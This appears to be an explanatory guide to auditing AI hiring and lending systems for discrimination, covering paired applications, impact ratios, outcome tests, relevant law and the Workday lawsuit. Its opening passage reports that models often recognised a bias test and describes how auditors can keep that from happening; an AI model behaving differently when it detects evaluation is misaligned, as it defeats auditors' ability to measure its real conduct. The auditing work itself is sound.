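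Models may also detect that they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four identical applications under different names, the models ranked them equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. But they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that they were hiding a preference. Submitting each copy separately avoids a side-by-side comparison that could reveal the test. The auditor should also use the employer's real instructions, full advertisements, and files like those the system normally receives.

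Yashwant and colleagues warn that a language model used to write the copies may accidentally change an applicant's apparent qualifications. They recommend writing the neutral file before adding the group signal, and using one model family to write the files and another to judge them. If only the name changes, find-and-replace is safer.

The most important limitation is that a paired test can miss rules that exclude more of one group because of other details in the file. Suppose a system rejects everyone with a career gap, and women have more career gaps than men. The system rejects both the man's and the woman's copies of a file with a gap, so the test finds no difference, even though the rule excludes more women.

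Details other than names can also reveal an applicant's group. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 4,100 résumés without names, written for jobs in Singapore. The models could infer ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages an applicant spoke, and usually sex from hobbies and activities. Versions with details typical of Chinese and White men tended to do best, and those with details typical of Malay and Indian women worst.

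An auditor can change these details too, but must then decide whether they are legitimate qualifications. In an example from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model rejected an applicant for a technology job, then accepted the same résumé after the researchers added fluent Spanish and some translation work. The model could have been responding to ethnicity or to a useful skill. Tan and colleagues tried to limit this problem by leaving out jobs that required a particular language. When only the stated languages differed, all four models they tested still chose the version typical of Chinese applicants most often.

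Changing only the applicant's name measures how the system responds to the name. An auditor who wants to know whether the system disadvantages real women applicants, with their own work histories and hobbies, needs more than this test.

### When the auditor cannot run the test

Some systems don't receive the applicant's name. If a scoring model uses only income, debts and repayment history, changing the name cannot change the score. The measured gap will be exactly zero, even if those inputs disadvantage one group.

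Recorded gameplay, which the pymetrics models scored, is difficult to alter for similar reasons. A record of someone's choices and reaction times has no name to replace, and nobody knows how the same person would have played as a member of another group. The auditor could invent records, but would have to guess which differences between men's and women's play to include.

Credit files make this kind of test difficult because they belong to real people. An invented applicant has no file, and if the auditor changes a real applicant's name, the lender may not find that person's file. With the lender's help, the auditor could skip the search and give the model an edited file directly. Agarwal and colleagues could change the neighbourhood because they wrote the models' inputs themselves.

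*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) lists further obstacles to testing, including query fees, limits on the number of requests and European data-protection rules. By choosing the most informative cases, the paper's method estimated one gap in accuracy with 144 queries instead of 5,956. However, it needs scores and the correct answer for each case, so it cannot replace a paired test of yes-or-no hiring decisions.

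An auditor who has only logs cannot run a paired test, because nobody submitted the second copy. Comparing similar applicants in the logs is a poor substitute, since they may differ in ways the logs do not record. If two systems decided the same cases, the auditor may still be able to use the cycle test.

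## Comparing selection rates and later outcomes

An auditor with only one system's logs can still see how often it accepted each group, and may be able to find out how the accepted applicants did later. Tests that use this information, like paired tests, examine each system on its own, so they can detect a bias that several systems share.

### The impact ratio

Suppose a system accepts 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women who apply for a job. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so

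impact ratio for women = 30% / 50% = 0.60

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from American federal guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact. This system fails.

The rule does not account for sample size. If a system accepts 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is again 0.60, but a gap of two people could easily be chance. The ratio can also make a large difference look small. A system that accepts 95% of men and 90% of women easily passes with a ratio of 0.95, yet it rejects women twice as often as men. The auditor should therefore report the counts and a significance test along with the ratio.

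Pooling different jobs can hide a disparity completely, as in this made-up example:

| | Men accepted | Women accepted | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 90 of 300 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 170 of 400 (42.5%) | 195 of 400 (48.8%) | 1.00 |

The system fails the four-fifths rule in both jobs, and in each job chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. When the two jobs are pooled, women are selected at a higher rate than men because most women applied for the job that is easier to get. Men's pooled rate is 0.87 times women's, so the system passes for both sexes. The pymetrics models also passed when Bommasani and colleagues pooled all positions, though about a tenth of the positions failed for Black applicants.

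Pooling can also create a disparity. If an employer accepted men and women at the same rate for each job, but women applied mostly for the more selective jobs, the pooled ratio of women's acceptance rate to men's could fall below 0.80. The auditor should calculate the ratio for each job and correct for the number of jobs tested.

An impact ratio also doesn't account for how qualified the applicants are. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a low approval rate may only reflect differences in creditworthiness. The usual remedy is to compare applicants with the same income, credit score and so on, which statisticians call a benchmark test. *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) describes two ways this test can mislead. If the logs lack something the lender used, such as savings, the remaining gap may not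 be discrimination. And if the analyst adjusts for too much, the test can miss real discrimination. For example, suppose police search people more readily in neighbourhoods with many minority residents, but treat everyone within a neighbourhood alike. An analyst who compares people only within the same neighbourhood will not detect this discrimination.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

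American law prohibits two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally basing a decision on a protected trait such as race or sex, as when an employer rejects women because they are women. Disparate impact means using a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Rejecting everyone with a career gap may qualify, if women have more gaps and the gaps have little to do with the job.

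Coots and colleagues describe how a disparate-impact claim works in lending. The plaintiff identifies a specific practice and shows that it produces a statistically significant disparity. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. According to Coots and colleagues, creditworthiness is the only business justification that courts have accepted, so a lender cannot defend a higher price by arguing that some customers are willing to pay more.

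The economists' distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination does not match the legal distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. If a system takes an applicant's sex into account, both of the economists' types are closer to disparate treatment, even when the system's predictions about women are accurate. A system that never receives the applicant's sex can still have a disparate impact.

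Removing a system's response to group membership may therefore leave a disparity. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* tested this on public data about income and criminal risk. Some decisions changed when the program neutralised protected traits. Correcting those decisions raised the impact ratio a good deal, but not to parity, because the features that counted as merit were correlated with the protected traits.

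Each test bears on these claims differently:

- A paired test shows whether a signal of group membership changes decisions, which is evidence of disparate treatment. A court may still want evidence of what the employer intended.
- A reversal in the cycle test is similar evidence if the auditor assigned the applicants' sex at random. With real applicants, who may differ in other ways, it could support either kind of claim.
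- An impact ratio supports the first step of a disparate-impact claim. It does not show whether the employer can justify the practice.
- Outcome tests can support both kinds of claim, as Gaebler and Goel note, but they cannot distinguish a deliberate double standard from an accidental one.

### Current legal requirements

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to get an independent bias audit every year. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* notes that the audit must report selection rates and impact ratios. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and still comply, though the figure might help someone who sues under another law.

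The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) classifies systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must manage risks, examine the training data for bias, and build in human oversight and automatic logging. Organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may help an auditor who needs past decisions. The Act passed in 2024 with these duties due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

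In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers both disparate treatment and disparate impact in employment. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and private plaintiffs are still bringing disparate-impact claims.

Under US federal law, the Fair Housing Act covers home loans and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit in general. Coots and colleagues report that American courts have read both acts as prohibiting disparate impact. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a rule under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act would no longer prohibit it. The change would matter most for personal loans, which the Fair Housing Act does not cover. Rules are changing in both Europe and America, so an auditor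 needs to check which version was in force when the system made its decisions.

### The Workday case

The best-known American lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, which began in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to screen applicants, and the plaintiffs allege that it discriminates against those who are Black, female, disabled or over 40. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court first let the suit proceed because it found it plausible that employers had delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday, which could make Workday their "agent".

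On June 22, 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' latest claims against Workday (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). Under California law, Workday can be directly liable for its own part in screening applicants, even if its customers are not. The law can apply even when the applicant and the job are in other states, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the software from its headquarters in California.

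The judge also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people by using proxies such as medical leave. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) mentions gaps in employment as another alleged proxy. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the procedure for adding it. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July the judge refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows applicants to bring disparate-impact claims about age.

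None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday told reporters that the claims are false and that its technology considers only job qualifications, not protected traits. Even if the technology does work that way, this mainly rebuts a claim of disparate treatment, not one of disparate impact.

The case also shows how hard it can be to get logs. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes a May 29 order on what Workday must hand over. The court let Workday withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. It also did not require Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no right to obtain the data on demand, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. The plaintiffs did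 get access to the workforce and compliance reports that Workday files as an employer, because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff.

### Becker's outcome test

Selection rates do not show whether a lender has a double standard. The economist Gary Becker proposed looking at what happens after the decision. If a bank's Black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may be lending only to exceptionally safe Black applicants.

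The argument works best for marginal applicants, those the bank only just accepts. Their chance of repaying is about equal to the cut-off, so if marginal borrowers from two groups repay at different rates, the groups face different cut-offs. Onuchic notes that the main difficulty is working out who is marginal. Most analysts instead compare the average repayment rates of all accepted applicants, which also depend on how many people are far above the cut-off.

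Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a loan:

| Chance of repaying | Applicants from group A | Applicants from group B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 10 |
| 70% | 20 | 20 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 |
| 30% | 20 | 40 |

Suppose a lender accepts anyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying. It accepts 80 people from group A, of whom 62 repay on average (77.5%), and 60 from group B, of whom 41 repay (68.3%). The outcome test wrongly suggests that the lender is stricter with group A, whose repayment rate is higher because it has more applicants who are almost certain to repay.

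Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Gaebler and Goel illustrate it with two groups that face the same 50% cut-off but repay 71% and 64% of the time.

### Combining decisions and outcomes

Gaebler and Goel's "robust outcome test" indicates discrimination against a group only if a lender accepts applicants from that group less often than other applicants, and those it accepts repay more often than other borrowers. If only one of these is true, the test is inconclusive.

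Suppose the applicants are the same, but the lender raises the cut-off for group B and keeps group A's at 50%. The lender still accepts 80% of group A, and 77.5% of those borrowers repay.

| Cut-off for B | Share of B accepted | Accepted B borrowers who repay | Outcome test alone | Robust test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 68.3% | Bias against A | Inconclusive |
| 65% | 30% | 76.7% | Bias against A | Inconclusive |
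| 80% | 10% | 90.0% | Bias against B | Bias against B |

In the second row, the lender discriminates against group B, but the ordinary outcome test indicates bias against group A. The robust test does not indicate bias against group A, but it also fails to detect the discrimination against group B. It detects discrimination only in the last row.

Gaebler and Goel prove that when the robust test indicates discrimination, the group does face a higher cut-off, provided that the monotone likelihood ratio property holds. This means that among applicants with the same chance of repaying, the share who belong to group B moves in only one direction as that chance rises. In the example, the share falls from 67% among applicants with a 30% chance to 60%, 50% and then 20% among those with a 90% chance.

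Under this condition, one group is stronger than the other, meaning that if both faced the same cut-off, its acceptance and repayment rates would be at least as high as the other group's. Suppose a lender accepts applicants from group B less often than those from the other group, but its group B borrowers repay more often. An equal or lower cut-off for group B could not produce the higher repayment rate if B is the weaker group, or the lower acceptance rate if B is the stronger one. Group B must therefore face a higher cut-off in either case, so the auditor does not need to know which group is stronger.

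The condition can fail when a lender finds it much easier to tell good borrowers from bad in one group. A 2024 preprint of Gaebler and Goel's *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* gives an example in which every applicant needs at least a 50% chance of repaying. The lender accepts 50% of the first group, who repay 62% of the time, and 38% of the second group, who repay 67% of the time. The robust test wrongly reports discrimination against the second group. That group's chances of repaying are more spread out, so fewer of its applicants reach the cut-off, but those who do are more likely to repay. An AI system might produce this pattern if it had much richer data on one group than on the other.

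To see how common such failures are, Gaebler and Goel estimated the chances of success in real data on loans, bail, police searches and law school admissions. The condition held approximately in all four. They also simulated decisions with many pairs of cut-offs, and the robust test was almost always correct when it was conclusive. It was often inconclusive for law schools, where the groups differed most.

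They also applied the test to 2.8 million police stops by 56 California agencies in 2022. Because a search harms the person searched, the signs reverse, and the test indicates discrimination if police search a group more often and find contraband less often. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and was inconclusive in nearly all the others. The ordinary outcome test suggested that about a third of the agencies were biased against white people relative to Black people. That conflicts with most other research on policing, so infra-marginality probably explains it.

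The robust test can also tolerate some randomness. In the preprint, Gaebler and Goel extend the proof to decision-makers whose probability of accepting rises gradually with the applicant's chance of success:

probability of accepting = 1 / (1 + e^(λ × (t − u)))

Here u is the applicant's chance of success, t is the group's cut-off, and λ measures how sharply the decision changes around the cut-off. The proof allows t to differ between groups but requires λ to be the same for every group. This decision rule resembles a language model that samples its answers, although a model might respond less sharply to one group's files.

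The robust test detects some biases that the cycle test cannot. In the earlier example, two lenders each take 10 points off every woman's score. Among the applicants the first lender accepts, men repay 75% of the time and women 80%. At the second lender, the figures are 80% for men and 85% for women. Both lenders also accept women less often, so the robust test detects the bias at each one.

The test doesn't establish why a lender holds groups to different standards. Gaebler and Goel measure cut-offs against applicants' true chances of repaying, given the information available when the lender decides. A lender that mistakenly underestimates women's chances therefore counts as holding women to a higher standard. If the lender accurately predicts that a group is less likely to repay and applies one cut-off to everybody, the test should find no difference in standards, even though the lender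 may be using group membership illegally.

The auditor needs to know whether accepted applicants succeeded, but not how rejected ones would have done. For loans, repayment is a fairly objective measure. Hiring is harder to test. If managers underrate the women they supervise, women's recorded performance will be too low, and the test may not detect that women had to meet a higher standard to be hired. An employer must also wait months or years before it knows how well its new staff perform.

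### When the system learns different things about each group

Gaebler and Goel's condition may be hard to defend if a system has far more information about some applicants than others. *A Robust Test of Prejudice for Discrimination Experiments* (Martin and Marx, 2022) offers a test that works whatever a decision-maker learns about each group. As Onuchic describes it, the test's condition in hiring is that the rejected members of one group would have been more productive, on average, than the accepted members of the other.

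Suppose a lender applies one cut-off to everybody and its estimates are right on average. It accepts everyone whose estimated chance of repaying is at or above the cut-off and rejects everyone below it. The rejected women's average chance of repaying must then be lower than the accepted men's, however much the lender knew about either group. If instead 70% of the rejected women would have repaid and only 65% of the accepted men did, the cut-off for women must have been above 70% and the cut-off for men no higher than 65%.

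A positive result is strong evidence of a double standard, but few systems are likely to be biased enough to give a positive result. In the last row of the previous example, the lender required a 50% chance of repayment from group A and 80% from group B. Of the applicants it rejected from group B, 48.9% would have repaid, while 77.5% of its borrowers from group A did. Martin and Marx's test would therefore miss the bias, although the robust test detects it.

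Inaccurate estimates can also produce a positive test result. A lender with a single cut-off might underestimate women's creditworthiness so badly that the women it rejects are safer borrowers than the men it accepts. The auditor should therefore check the system's estimates before calling it prejudiced.

The biggest practical obstacle is that the auditor must know how rejected applicants would have done. Researchers can design experiments that provide this information, and Martin and Marx demonstrate their test on a laboratory experiment by Reuben, Sapienza and Zingales and on Bertrand and Mullainathan's study of résumés. Ordinary hiring and lending logs don't contain it.

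A lender could find out whether the people it normally rejects would repay by approving a small random sample of them. Researchers could also use differences between decision-makers. Onuchic describes a study of bail by Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, who used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, which shows how such people behave when they are free. Similarly, if applicants went at random to one of two lenders, repayments to the more lenient lender could show how some people rejected by the stricter one would have repaid, but not people whom both lenders reject.

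### An audit of a fintech lender

In December 2025, Coots and colleagues published an outcome-based audit of a large American online lender. Software approved the loans and set the interest rates without human intervention. The main data covered 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019. They included each borrower's monthly repayments and every variable that the lender's model used to estimate risk. The researchers also had 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023.

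The audit compared profits. If a lender sets each interest rate to match the borrower's risk, loans to different groups should earn about the same return. A higher return from one group suggests that its members paid too much. Comparing returns largely avoids infra-marginality, because a lender can accept both safe and risky borrowers and charge the risky ones more. Default rates can differ between groups even when the lender prices every loan correctly.

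Coots and colleagues measured profit by the annual internal rate of return, the interest rate at which a group's repayments are worth what the lender paid out. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with between 8.3% and 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3%, compared with 9.1% for women. Relative to their actual risk, Black borrowers and men therefore got favourable prices, and women paid too much.

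Two innocent explanations do not seem to account for the lower profits on loans to Black and male borrowers. The lender was cautious and wanted a higher return from riskier borrowers, but Black and male borrowers were among the riskiest groups, so caution should have made their loans more profitable. These borrowers may also have been better at shopping around and accepted only good offers, but the pattern remained when the researchers estimated what would have happened if everyone had accepted the first offer.

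The most likely cause is that the lender misjudged risk. It withheld its own risk scores, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same variables, leaving out race and sex. Their model underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated the risk for women. The lender's prices fit this explanation, because among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white ones, and women less often than men.

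Adding race and sex to the researchers' model corrected these errors. In their simulation, it also lowered the approval rate by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and 0.5 points for men, and raised it by 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates rose by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men. But the lender could not legally use such a model, because making decisions depend on race and sex would be disparate treatment, even if the lender was trying to remove a disparate impact.

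The audit covers one company's loan prices and does not test whether the company approved applicants fairly. If a lender refused loans to a random half of its Black applicants and offered the rest fair terms, a comparison of profits would not detect the discrimination. The company also did not know its customers' race or sex, so the data contained estimates based on names and locations. Such estimates can make racial gaps look smaller than they are. Still, the audit found unequal prices that a comparison of approval rates would not have revealed.

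### Choosing a test

An auditor who can submit cases should usually start with paired applications. An auditor who has only logs can start by computing impact ratios for each position, then use the robust outcome test if reliable outcomes are available. The cycle test is most useful when several systems have decided the same cases, outcomes are missing, and the auditor has good reason to believe the systems share a ranking.

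| Test | Data required | What the auditor must be able to defend | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle test | Decisions by two or more systems on the same cases, each applicant's group, and a way to estimate random error | Within each group, the systems rank applicants the same way and keep their cut-offs fixed | Bias that the systems share |
| Paired applications | Permission to submit cases | The copies differ only in the group signal, and the system does not change between them | Rules that exclude a group through other details, such as career gaps |
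| Selection rates | One system's decisions and each applicant's group, separately for each position | To infer discrimination from a gap: the groups are similarly qualified | Bias against a group whose applicants are stronger |
| Robust outcome test | The same, plus later outcomes for accepted applicants | The outcomes are accurate, and one group's share of applicants moves in only one direction as the chance of success rises | Moderate bias, especially when the groups differ greatly |
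| Martin and Marx's test | Decisions, and outcomes for both accepted and rejected applicants | The system's estimates are right on average for each group | All but severe bias |
| Profit comparison | Loan amounts, repayments and each borrower's group | The lender wants the same return from everyone, or its attitude to risk cannot explain the gap | Unfair refusals to lend |
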